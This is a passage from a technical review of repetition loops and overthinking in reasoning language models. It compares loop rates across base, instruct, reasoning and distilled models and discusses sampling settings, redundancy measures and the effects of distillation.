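
Like the OpenThinker3 students, s1-32B could therefore loop without reinforcement learning of its own. The experiment also supports the idea that loops appear when a model has to keep writing after it has nothing useful to add. It is weaker evidence about natural "wait" spirals, because the researchers inserted the interruptions where the model would have stopped. They also did not run the same test on the original instruct model, so it is unclear whether training on the 1,000 traces made loops more likely, less likely, or neither.

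Later work found little benefit in adding "Wait". *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that s1-32B improved after the fourth "Wait" and got worse after the fifth. Longer reasoning appeared to help mostly because the shorter traces had been cut off, which lowered their scores. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a similar test on a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The researchers removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" and had it continue. It used more tokens, but this did not restore the usual gains from longer reasoning. The model had been trained to finish within a short budget, so other reasoning models might respond differently.

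### Faults outside the model

Endless output can also come from the software and settings people use to run a model, which often differ from the developer's. After the release of QwQ-32B, users complained of endless generations and repeated text. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, investigated the problem in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Many users had turned on a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Unsloth found that the penalty interfered with the other sampling steps and could itself cause endless generation unless users changed the order of the steps.

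To test this, Unsloth asked QwQ-32B to program the game Flappy Bird. With the changed order, the program ran. With the standard order and a mild repetition penalty, the model produced some loops and faulty code, and with a strong penalty the code became nonsense. Code has to reuse names and punctuation, so a repetition penalty probably pushes the model toward wrong tokens. Unsloth's corrected command leaves the ordinary repetition penalty out of its list of steps, which may be why the fix works. Unsloth notes that turning the penalty off also works.

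The full-precision model failed in the same way without the fix, so the failure did not depend on quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Unsloth also confirmed that llama.cpp was splitting text into the right tokens. This was troubleshooting on one prompt and gives no failure rates, but it shows that a setting meant to prevent loops may cause them in a user's output.

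Chat templates also cause trouble. A template turns a conversation into a single text and marks where each turn begins and ends. QwQ's template already contains the marker that opens the reasoning, so some programs failed to display the trace properly. A program that doesn't recognize the marker that ends a turn can let the model keep writing after it has answered.

These faults make individual complaints hard to interpret. *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, repeating itself even at its low reasoning setting. Sometimes it never answered, and sometimes it recovered and answered well. This happened with three hosting companies, so a fault at one of them is an unlikely cause, but a shared template or something in the user's prompt could still explain it. The warnings from Qwen and DeepSeek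 are better evidence that the models themselves can loop, because developers are less likely to run their own models incorrectly.

### Advice for newer models

Recommended settings have changed since R1. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Together AI, a company that hosts models, passes on DeepSeek's recommendation of temperature 1 with *p* = 1, which means sampling from the model's full, unadjusted distribution. DeepSeek evidently no longer thinks its model needs a lower temperature to stay coherent. Together AI warns that low temperatures can "collapse the reasoning trace" and make answers worse, and it advises users to limit length with a token cap instead. It does not say whether a collapsed trace loops or ends too early, so this may be a different failure from the endless repetition that DeepSeek reported for R1.

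## How much reasoning is spent on easy problems

Overthinking is harder for users to notice than looping, because a model that overthinks usually still finishes with the right answer. To measure it, researchers have to work out which parts of a successful trace were unnecessary. Chen and colleagues made the first systematic measurement. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than ordinary instruct models, or about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer.

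They also ran both models on larger sets of mathematics problems, including ASDIV (2,305 elementary-school word problems) and MATH500 (500 competition problems), and compared them with two instruct models.

| Model | ASDIV accuracy | ASDIV tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | 166 | 75.4% | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 96.3% | 213 | 86.8% | 593 |
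| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

The extra text came with a clear gain in accuracy on the competition problems. On the elementary ones, the reasoning models wrote about four times as much, and their accuracy rose by around one percentage point.

Chen and colleagues had a language model split each response into solutions, defined as stretches of text that state an answer. The reasoning models mostly gave two to four solutions per problem, and they gave more on easy problems than on hard ones. On the two easiest of MATH500's five levels, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and R1 averaged 4.6. On the two hardest, they averaged 3.0 and 3.9, even though their responses to these problems were longer.

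Chen and colleagues defined two measures of efficiency:

- Outcome efficiency, the measure that gave 4.3% for 2 + 3, is *t*/*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the response and *t* the number up to the first correct answer. A response with no correct solution scores 0. The score for a test set is the average over all its problems.
- Process efficiency is *D*/*T*, where *D* is the number of tokens in solutions that use a method not yet seen in that response, whether or not they are correct.

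In the response to 2 + 3, the solutions that introduced a new method made up 323 of the 901 tokens, so process efficiency was 35.8%. Typical responses were more efficient on both measures. On ASDIV, outcome efficiency was 41.9% for QwQ and 45.9% for R1, and on MATH500 it was just over 50% for both. Process efficiency was between 62% and 71% on every test set.

In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct, so later solutions seldom improved the answer. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, the third tended to try a new one, and new methods became rarer from the fourth on. In the remaining responses, less than 8%, a later solution was the first to be correct. Because there is no way to know in advance which answers need checking, some of the tokens counted as wasted are needed to catch those errors.

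### How early the model could have stopped

Outcome efficiency depends on when the trace first states an answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead measured how early a model could have given the correct answer if interrupted. They divided each correct trace into *N* steps, cutting at paragraph breaks and before words such as "So" and "Wait". They then kept the first *k* steps, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model give a final answer without further reasoning. The redundancy of the trace is 1 − *k\**/*N*, where *k\** is the smallest number of steps that gives the correct answer.

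In one problem, log *x*² is defined for *x* < *a* or *x* > *b*, and R1 has to find *a* + *b*. The logarithm exists whenever *x* is not 0, so *a* and *b* are both 0. R1 established this in its first step and then wrote 85 more. In those steps it repeatedly derived the same result and went through other possible readings of the notation, including the natural logarithm and the logarithm of 2 to base *x*. *k\** is 1 and *N* is 86, so the redundancy is 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. On a problem about converting between number bases, R1 needed all 45 of its steps, so the redundancy is 0.

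Zhai and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 60 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 150 problems from MATH500. They sampled three traces per problem at temperature 0.7 and kept the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer. As a check, they also gave partial traces to GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, and asked it to find the answer using only that reasoning.

| Redundancy | R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
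|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.8% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 90.6% |
| MATH500 | 69.0% | 91.0% | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| MATH500, easiest level | 71.5% | 94.7% | 73.1% | 93.9% |
| MATH500, hardest level | 58.9% | 84.7% | 46.1% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, outside judge | 58.1% | 59.7% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| MATH500, outside judge | 58.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 31.0% |

All four models had less redundancy on the hardest problems than on the easiest, and used more of their reasoning on harder problems. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average *k\** rose from 1.6 steps to 19 for R1 and from 1 to 30.5 for Qwen3. The exact figures for R1 are somewhat uncertain, because a robustness check on the same data gives about 76% on MATH500, while the main results give 69%.

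The larger difficulty is that *k\** cannot be less than 1. If a model can answer a problem without any reasoning, every step after the first counts as redundant, whatever it contains. Another example from Zhai and colleagues has this problem. R1 has to count the ways to seat people around a circle when some may not sit together. Its first step only sets up the method, but that was enough for a correct final answer, so the other 140 steps count as redundant, including any that carried out the calculation. Either R1 could compute the answer from the set-up without writing out the calculation, or the answer was already familiar from training, since these problems have been public for years.

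In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the reasoning closed before it began. The models solved 69.1% of MATH500 on average, compared with 94.6% after full reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 81.6% without the reasoning. The models could still work through a problem in the answer, which could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The results therefore show that many of these problems don't need a long trace, but not that the models could answer them at once.

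A high redundancy score therefore depends partly on ability. If two models write the same trace and one of them can solve the problem from its opening lines, that model gets the higher score. This may be why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the weakest of the four, appears less wasteful than R1, its teacher. An ordinary model could also score 90% by writing out a ten-step solution to a problem it could have answered immediately, though this would not normally be called overthinking. Zhai and colleagues did not test any ordinary models, so their results do not show how much of the redundancy is specific to reasoning models.

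The outside judge avoids part of this problem, because it may be unable to solve the task from the opening lines. Its figures are lower in every case, and for Qwen3 they are between 31% and 34% instead of about 91%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini. In either case, many of the steps Qwen3 could have skipped contained information that another reader needed, so the 91% does not mean that nine-tenths of the trace repeats what came before.

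Reasoning that is redundant in hindsight is also hard to cut with a stopping rule. Zhai and colleagues tried ending R1's reasoning as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This removed 68% of the words but reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation.

### The same model with reasoning switched off

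Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the two modes can be compared on the same weights. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and also tested models distilled from R1, for a total of 14 models. On simple questions, the thinking modes took five to twenty times as long with little or no gain in accuracy.

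For the largest Qwen3 model, the benefit depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Accuracy without / with thinking | Words without / with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems, first grade | 97.4% / 100% | 47 / 320 |
| Word problems, fifth grade | 76.0% / 90.4% | 127 / 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% / 91.5% | 118 / 1,022 |
| Date arithmetic, easiest level | 95.9% / 99.4% | 71 / 261 |
| Date arithmetic, hardest level | 8.7% / 45.4% | 324 / 3,336 |

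Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because easy tasks don't need it and very hard ones exceed what the model can represent. Their claim about easy tasks is more convincing than their claim about very hard ones, since the thinking mode still answered about five times as many questions correctly as the non-thinking mode at the hardest level of date arithmetic. Some of the length on hard questions may come from loops, because they used greedy decoding and their figures do not separate looping responses from other long ones.

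Thinking improved results on simple reasoning tasks mostly for models below 4 to 8 billion parameters. It brought almost no benefit on tasks that mainly required finding or recalling a fact, including questions where the right response is to say that the supplied passage does not contain the answer. Guan and colleagues also cite work by Fan and colleagues on problems with a missing premise as a source of reasoning failures. Such problems could help show the effects of training, because an outcome reward needs a known answer to check against. A model trained only on solvable problems gets no practice at concluding that a problem has no solution.

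To describe what the extra text contains, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide traces from four large models into parts that each propose an answer. It also labelled how each part related to earlier ones, for example as a check, a correction, a return to an earlier path or a new approach. Linking the proposed answers in order produces a graph of the trace. Two patterns were common. In the "Explorer" pattern, the model may find the right answer early but keeps considering alternatives. In the "Late Landing" pattern, it converges on one answer near the end. Zhang and colleagues identify excessive checking and excessive exploration as the main causes of overthinking. This describes what the models do but doesn't explain why training produced the habit.

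Comparing the two modes gives some evidence about the cause. Qwen3 can answer a first-grade problem in 47 words and writes the long version when in thinking mode, so its weights don't make long answers inevitable. But Qwen trained both modes, and the short answers are no more a product of the base model than the long ones.

### Ordinary models that prefer thinking to acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) found overthinking in ordinary models too, although they used the word in a different sense. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, they had 19 models work as agents on real software bugs. An agent can run commands and read the results, so it constantly has to choose between trying something and reasoning about what would happen. The paper defines overthinking as relying on the model's own predictions instead of seeking or using feedback.

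Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 10, without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. It looked for three behaviours: long planning with little action, issuing several dependent commands without waiting for results, and giving up or declaring the task finished without checking. Four experts also scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

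Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for ordinary models. In both groups, higher scores went with fewer solved bugs, and the drop was steeper for ordinary models. Ordinary models also scored above zero, so a model can prefer internal prediction without reasoning training. Small models scored high with or without reasoning training. Across three sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5 instruct models averaged 5.0, while the models distilled from R1 averaged 6.7.

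Some closer comparisons show no effect of reasoning training. QwQ-32B scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same developer, scored 2.31. R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this is because R1 had little reinforcement learning on software tasks and is very large. Alternatively, the difference in averages may mostly reflect which models were in each group.

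The scores are also a poor measure of length. An agent that gives up too early gets a high score even if it has written very little. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.8 at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high, so more reasoning went with slightly less overthinking by this measure. When o1 issued commands through its built-in system instead of writing them as text, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. That drop is slightly larger than the difference between reasoning and ordinary models.

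### Reasoning past a correct answer

The overthinking described so far mainly wastes time and money. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish this verbose overthinking from a harmful kind, in which the model reaches the correct answer but then ends with a wrong one. They interrupted reasoning traces before the first line and after every line, made the model answer at each point, and recorded whether the answer was correct.

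Most of their tests used models that reason about images. In one example, a model had to say what would happen to a food web if the gulls disappeared. It first answered correctly that krill would decrease, then changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. Most of the harmful cases came from errors of logic or misreadings of the picture, and relatively few came from calculation errors.

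They also tested two text-only settings. On GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen3 model ended with the right answer 55.8% of the time. In another 22.1% of cases, it gave the right answer partway through but didn't end with it. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 58.3% and 33.3%. Stopping the model at its first correct answer every time would have raised its AIME accuracy to 91.7%.

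Nobody can do this without already knowing the answers, and the figures probably overstate how often a model had solved the problem. If a model picks at random among the four options of a GPQA question at each of five interruptions, it has a 76% chance of picking the right one at least once, which would count as reaching the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck were responsible, harmful cases should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions as on open-ended ones. In their image benchmarks, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for open-ended ones. This is reasonable evidence against pure guessing, but the two groups contain different questions. A model wavering between two plausible numbers could also give the correct one on an open-ended question without having settled on it.

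Guan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each interruption. They tested six models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 traces per question from each model. For every trace, they found the earliest point where the share of correct answers was highest. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after this point, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points lower than at the peak.

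| | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

The easiest problem set had the most surplus reasoning but lost the least accuracy. Extra text is mostly harmless on easy problems, though even a smaller surplus can lower accuracy more on harder ones. Most steps in the later parts of the traces did not change accuracy.

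These losses are still overestimates, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at every one of 30 interruptions, the best interruption will typically have about 12 correct answers out of 16, or 75%. The method would then give a loss of about 25 points, although the reasoning had changed nothing. When Guan and colleagues recalculated their results with four answers per interruption instead of sixteen, the average loss rose, as expected, from 9.03 to 11.07 points, and the surplus from 64.3% to 74.7%. Using more than sixteen would presumably lower both further. The distortion is worst when a model is unsure, which may partly explain why GPQA shows the largest loss.

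Despite the losses, these models averaged 72% accuracy at the end of the full trace, compared with 36% without reasoning.

Shortening traces did not necessarily reduce harmful overthinking either. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row. This cut the average trace from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Some models had evidently been recovering from temporary mistakes, and stopping early prevented this.

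### What the pattern says about the cause

Overthinking looks quite different from the text degeneration of base models. Chen and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the tokens belong to solutions that introduce a new method, whereas GPT-2's loops repeated the same phrase almost exactly. The effect of temperature also differs. GPT-2 almost stopped looping when sampled at temperature 1. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview at that temperature, and even the shortest correct ones contained 2.5 solutions on average, while the longest contained 4.1. If the extra solutions came from the same decoding problem as GPT-2's loops, sampling at temperature 1 would have left fewer of them.

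However, this contrast comes partly from the method. Zhai and colleagues studied only traces that ended in a correct answer, which excludes every endless loop. Their results therefore can't show how often wasted reasoning turns into a loop.

Reasoning training of some kind evidently makes models continue after they have solved a problem, since the instruct models gave one solution and stopped. The tendency could still be inherited, because instruct models have been trained to give tidy answers and none of these studies measured a base model. If base models also continue after solving a problem, then instruction tuning would have suppressed the tendency and reasoning training would have restored it.

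The measurements are even weaker evidence on whether imitation or reinforcement learning causes the redundancy. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned only by imitation, yet its traces were also highly redundant. Zhai and colleagues argue that its teacher's reward ignored length, which favoured longer reasoning, and that the student copied this. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no model trained with a different reward for comparison.

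The students in the study by Guan and colleagues are slightly better evidence. Three of them, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned from R1's traces. Between 65% and 69% of their reasoning came after the peak, with no steady trend by size, while the accuracy they lost fell from 13.4 points for the smallest to 8.9 for the largest. This would make sense if the students copied the length of their teacher's reasoning about equally well, but the smaller ones were worse at keeping a correct answer. Poor learning would then explain more of the lost accuracy than of the length. But the smaller students were also less accurate overall, so measurement noise may account for some of the difference.

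Surplus reasoning also varies a lot between developers. It was 41% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 74% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. On MATH500, gpt-oss-20b used 1,400 reasoning tokens per problem and was 93.6% accurate, while the Qwen3 model used 4,716 and was 96.0% accurate. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't inevitably produce long traces on easy problems. The difference could come from the reward, the example traces, or the reasoning effort the model was set to use, and we can't tell which from output length alone.

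## Loop rates before and after reasoning training

If reasoning training causes loops, they should be more common after it than before. Duan and colleagues tested this with LoopBench, 700 problems meant to provoke loops. GPT-5 wrote 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations: calculating square roots digit by digit, long division, and finding roots by Newton's method. The other four involve many dependent steps: the Tower of Hanoi, circles of truth-tellers and liars, shortest paths through a grid with obstacles, and puzzles about what rational people can deduce from each other's announcements. The instructions require the model to show every intermediate step.

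Some of these problems would push almost any model toward repetition. One Hanoi puzzle has 20 disks, so the full solution takes 1,048,575 moves, although a model may describe the pattern instead. Two of the four many-step problems that Duan and colleagues print as examples have no solution as stated. In the grid problem, each move changes the sum of the coordinates by one, and every point whose sum is divisible by 3 is an obstacle, except the start and the goal. A path from sum 0 to sum 36 has to pass through sum 3, so no path exists. In the deduction puzzle, each logician can see the other numbers in their row and knows that the whole row adds up to 50. They should all know their own numbers at once, but in the puzzle they deny it for 35 rounds. LoopBench therefore partly measures what a model does when a problem has no solution.

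### Numerical loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues tested 20 models with public weights. These are some of the rates at temperature 0.6, with related models next to each other:

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Student of a later R1 | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
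| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Student of R1 | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student of R1 | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Student of R1 | 17.1% | 44.9% |

Numerical loops were about as common in base models as in reasoning models. At temperature 0.1, they appeared in 38.9% of responses from Qwen3-8B-base and 25.3% from Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that reasoning models inherit numerical loops, or at least that reasoning training isn't needed to produce them. Differences in length also matter less here than elsewhere, because the arithmetic problems require hundreds of digits from every model. The main uncertainty is how many of these loops are real failures, since a correct answer with a long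 run of repeated digits can count as a loop. Correct arithmetic can't explain all of them, because at temperature 0.1 about half of the responses from each of the three Qwen2.5 instruct models contained a numerical loop, while only 43% of LoopBench is arithmetic.

Statement loops were more common in the reasoning models in every group. Duan and colleagues also tested six commercial models with thinking switched on and off. With thinking on, all six had more statement loops and five had fewer numerical loops. The highest rate of statement loops was only 4.9%. These rates may be too low, because some providers show only a summary of the trace, which could hide loops.

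The two kinds of loop also respond differently to temperature. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had statement loops in 61.4% of its responses at temperature 0.1, 44.9% at 0.6 and 3.9% at 1. At the same temperatures, Qwen3-8B-base had numerical loops in 38.9%, 20.6% and 19.9%. Once digits start to repeat, the next digit may be so predictable that the model rarely leaves the loop, even at temperature 1. Duan and colleagues also used nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 at that temperature, which would make leaving the loop harder by removing unlikely tokens that could end it.

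Statement loops were much rarer on ordinary tests. At temperature 0.6, no base or instruct model had them in more than 0.5% of its answers to 200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. QwQ-32B and the two larger Qwen3 reasoning models had none, Qwen3-8B had them in 1.5% of its answers, and the R1-Distill-Qwen models had them in between 4.5% and 6.3%. So on ordinary questions at this temperature, reasoning models didn't generally loop more than base models, but the early models distilled from R1 did.

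### Longer responses have more chances to loop

Duan and colleagues count loops per response, not per token, so their rates do not adjust for the greater length of reasoning traces. Base and instruct models also seldom produce self-questioning text, so they have fewer chances to enter a statement loop.

To estimate roughly how much length could matter, suppose each stretch of text has the same small chance of starting a statement loop. If a response loops with probability *p*, one *m* times as long loops with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Qwen3-8B-base looped 1.7% of the time, so its responses would have to be 6.4 times as long to match Qwen3-8B's 10.4%. The factor is about 10 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to match QwQ-32B, and about 78 for it to match R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

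A 6- to 10-fold increase in length is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues switched on thinking in the largest Qwen3 model, it wrote about nine times as many words on grade-school problems and ten times as many on the hardest date arithmetic. Length alone might therefore explain the extra statement loops in Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B. It is unlikely to explain those in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where the factor is 78. That figure is very uncertain because the instruct model looped in only about four of its 700 responses, but even twice as many loops would leave a factor of 39. The chance of looping may also rise as a text gets longer, which would reduce the increases in length needed.

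A base model's low rate of statement loops is therefore only weak evidence against inheritance. A fairer test would give the base model a half-finished reasoning trace to continue, so that the text before the loop had the same length and style for both models.

### Students and their teachers

Pipis and colleagues measured loops on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Besides their usual rule for a loop, 20 occurrences of the same 30-gram (thirty consecutive units of text), they tried stricter ones, including one that required 60. The rates with greedy decoding were:

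| Model | At least 20 occurrences | At least 60 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped about seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues also found that the student looped more than the teacher on 198 questions from GPQA, and they attribute the gap to errors in learning.

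A stricter threshold makes little difference to this gap, but it lowers R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate from 37% to 22%, below that of OpenThinker3-1.5B. Many of that model's loops evidently ended or reached the token limit before the sixtieth repetition, perhaps because they started late or repeated long passages. A much looser rule, ten occurrences of a 10-gram, would raise QwQ-32B's rate to 49%, but when Pipis and colleagues inspected the additional responses, they found that nearly all were false positives, such as traces that repeatedly used the same algebraic expression.

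QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both started from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, so comparing them helps separate the effect of distillation from that of size. QwQ-32B went through reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only imitated R1's traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of its responses on the AIME, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. On LoopBench, their statement loop rates were 36.0% and 5.8%, respectively. The two models have about the same capacity, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

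This fits the learning-error explanation but doesn't establish it, because QwQ-32B is not R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's teacher and the two models learned from different data. Reinforcement learning may also have removed loops that QwQ-32B would otherwise have had, since a looping attempt earns no reward. Under either explanation, the comparison is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models loop.

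Distillation from a much larger model doesn't always cause frequent loops, either. DeepSeek made R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training Qwen3-8B-base on traces from a later version of R1. On LoopBench, it had fewer loops of both kinds than Qwen's own Qwen3-8B, and less than half as many numerical loops as the base model. Better traces or a better base model may have kept its loop rate down.

### A teacher stuck in its student's loop

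Unlike the letter-pairs trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B, another trace did trap QwQ-32B. In it, the student has to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student leaves the last digit out of one of its sums and concludes that this digit must be 0, which is not allowed. It starts again, makes the same mistake and reaches the same contradiction, then repeats this about five more times.

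Pipis and colleagues cut the trace at the first contradiction and had both models continue. With greedy decoding, QwQ-32B found the mistake in all five attempts and went on to the correct answer. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that QwQ-32B had escaped in 50 out of 50 attempts and the student in 19 out of 50. The learning-error explanation predicts this gap at a difficult step.

Later in the trace, the student keeps writing down sets of three digits that add up to 17 after it has found them all. When Pipis and colleagues cut the trace there, all five of QwQ-32B's greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. At temperature 0.7, 34 of QwQ-32B's 50 continuations made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

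The second cut is better evidence about inheritance. The next step was easy, and QwQ-32B had solved the whole problem from an earlier point in the same trace, so it probably failed here because of the text it was continuing. That would fit the self-reinforcement seen in base models. Pipis and colleagues similarly suggest that QwQ-32B, the teacher, may have picked up the confused style of its context, but they also think it may have learning errors of its own. A student's poor learning could therefore start the repetition, and an older tendency to continue patterns could then keep even a better model repeating.

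### Hard problems and the Phi-4 exception

If loops begin where a model cannot find the next step, they should be more common on hard problems. To test this, Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each AIME exam by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the five easiest with the five hardest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The other models showed the same pattern, except the two Phi-4 models.

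They ranked the problems at a temperature where loops are rare, so loops had little effect on which problems counted as hard. But reasoning models write longer traces on hard problems, which gives loops more time to develop. The result is therefore consistent with learning errors as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a constant chance of looping per token. Correcting for trace length would require measuring how far into each trace the loop began.

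The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. Pipis and colleagues read the responses and found that the models often solved the problem, began to present the answer, and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached this point more often on easy problems. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on over 1.4 million responses from OpenAI's o3-mini, each with a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The model may have had difficulty moving from one block to the other. This would still be an error in learning, but one unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics.

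These loops also resemble overthinking, since the model continues after finding the answer. But Phi-4-reasoning already had them before any reinforcement learning, so a reward that ignored length in Phi-4's own training cannot be the cause. At most, it could have learned them from o3-mini's traces.

### Instruct models

Pipis and colleagues also tested four instruct models. Because these models give shorter responses, they used a looser rule that counted a response as looping if a 30-gram occurred at least 10 times. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct hardly looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did, but less than their related reasoning models. The looser rule should exaggerate looping in the instruct models, so it cannot explain why they looped less. Token limits could explain some of the difference, since the limit was 3,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and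 14,000 for Phi-4, but 30,000 for the reasoning models.

In an appendix, Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. They argue that hard steps produce many loops only if the text also contains many restatements and fresh starts. These are common in reasoning traces but rare in the examples used to train instruct models.

This makes the learning-error explanation depend partly on the data, as in Li and colleagues' work on base models. It also predicts that students trained on traces with most of the restatements removed should loop less, even if the hard steps remain just as difficult for them. None of these studies tested that prediction. If removing the restatements makes no difference, then either difficulty alone is enough to cause loops or the loops come from somewhere else.

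### The dispute over size

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, and conclude that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Pipis and colleagues, however, report that larger models in the same family loop less. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of this disagreement.

On LoopBench at temperature 0.6, the total loop rate for the R1-Distill-Qwen models fell from 62.0% with 7 billion parameters to 56.3% with 14 billion and 50.0% with 32 billion. It also fell at the other two temperatures, from 92.1% to 66.9% at 0.1 and from 18.7% to 13.6% at 1. Qwen3's total rate at 0.6 stayed near 30% as the models grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, because statement loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%.

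For statement loops, which are probably the main kind on AIME problems, the LoopBench results agree fairly well with those of Pipis and colleagues. The rise in numerical loops is harder to interpret. Larger models may continue long calculations for longer, which gives them more time to get stuck. They may also be better at carrying a calculation through to the requested length, in which case some of the additional loops could be correct answers.

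The lack of an overall correlation is not surprising, because loop rates differ more between families than between sizes, so pooling all the models hides the effect of size within a family. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a total rate of 15.4%, less than a third of the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is four times its size. On the AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of its responses and OpenThinker3-7B in 10%. The R1-Distill-Qwen models also differ in more than size, because DeepSeek built the two smallest on versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics and the larger ones on general versions.

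An effect of size does not favour learning errors over inheritance, because base models also loop less as they get larger, up to a point (Li and colleagues found this for OPT). The difference between students and other models of the same size is better evidence for learning errors than the size trend within a family.

The absolute rates in the two studies are not comparable. Duan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 10% of its responses on the 2025 AIME at temperature 0.1, while Pipis and colleagues found a rate of 37% on both years' exams under greedy decoding. The studies used different loop criteria, and only Duan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty, a mild one on all the open models. The penalty may have suppressed many loops. It may also have affected the base and reasoning models differently, because in a long trace nearly every common word has already appeared.

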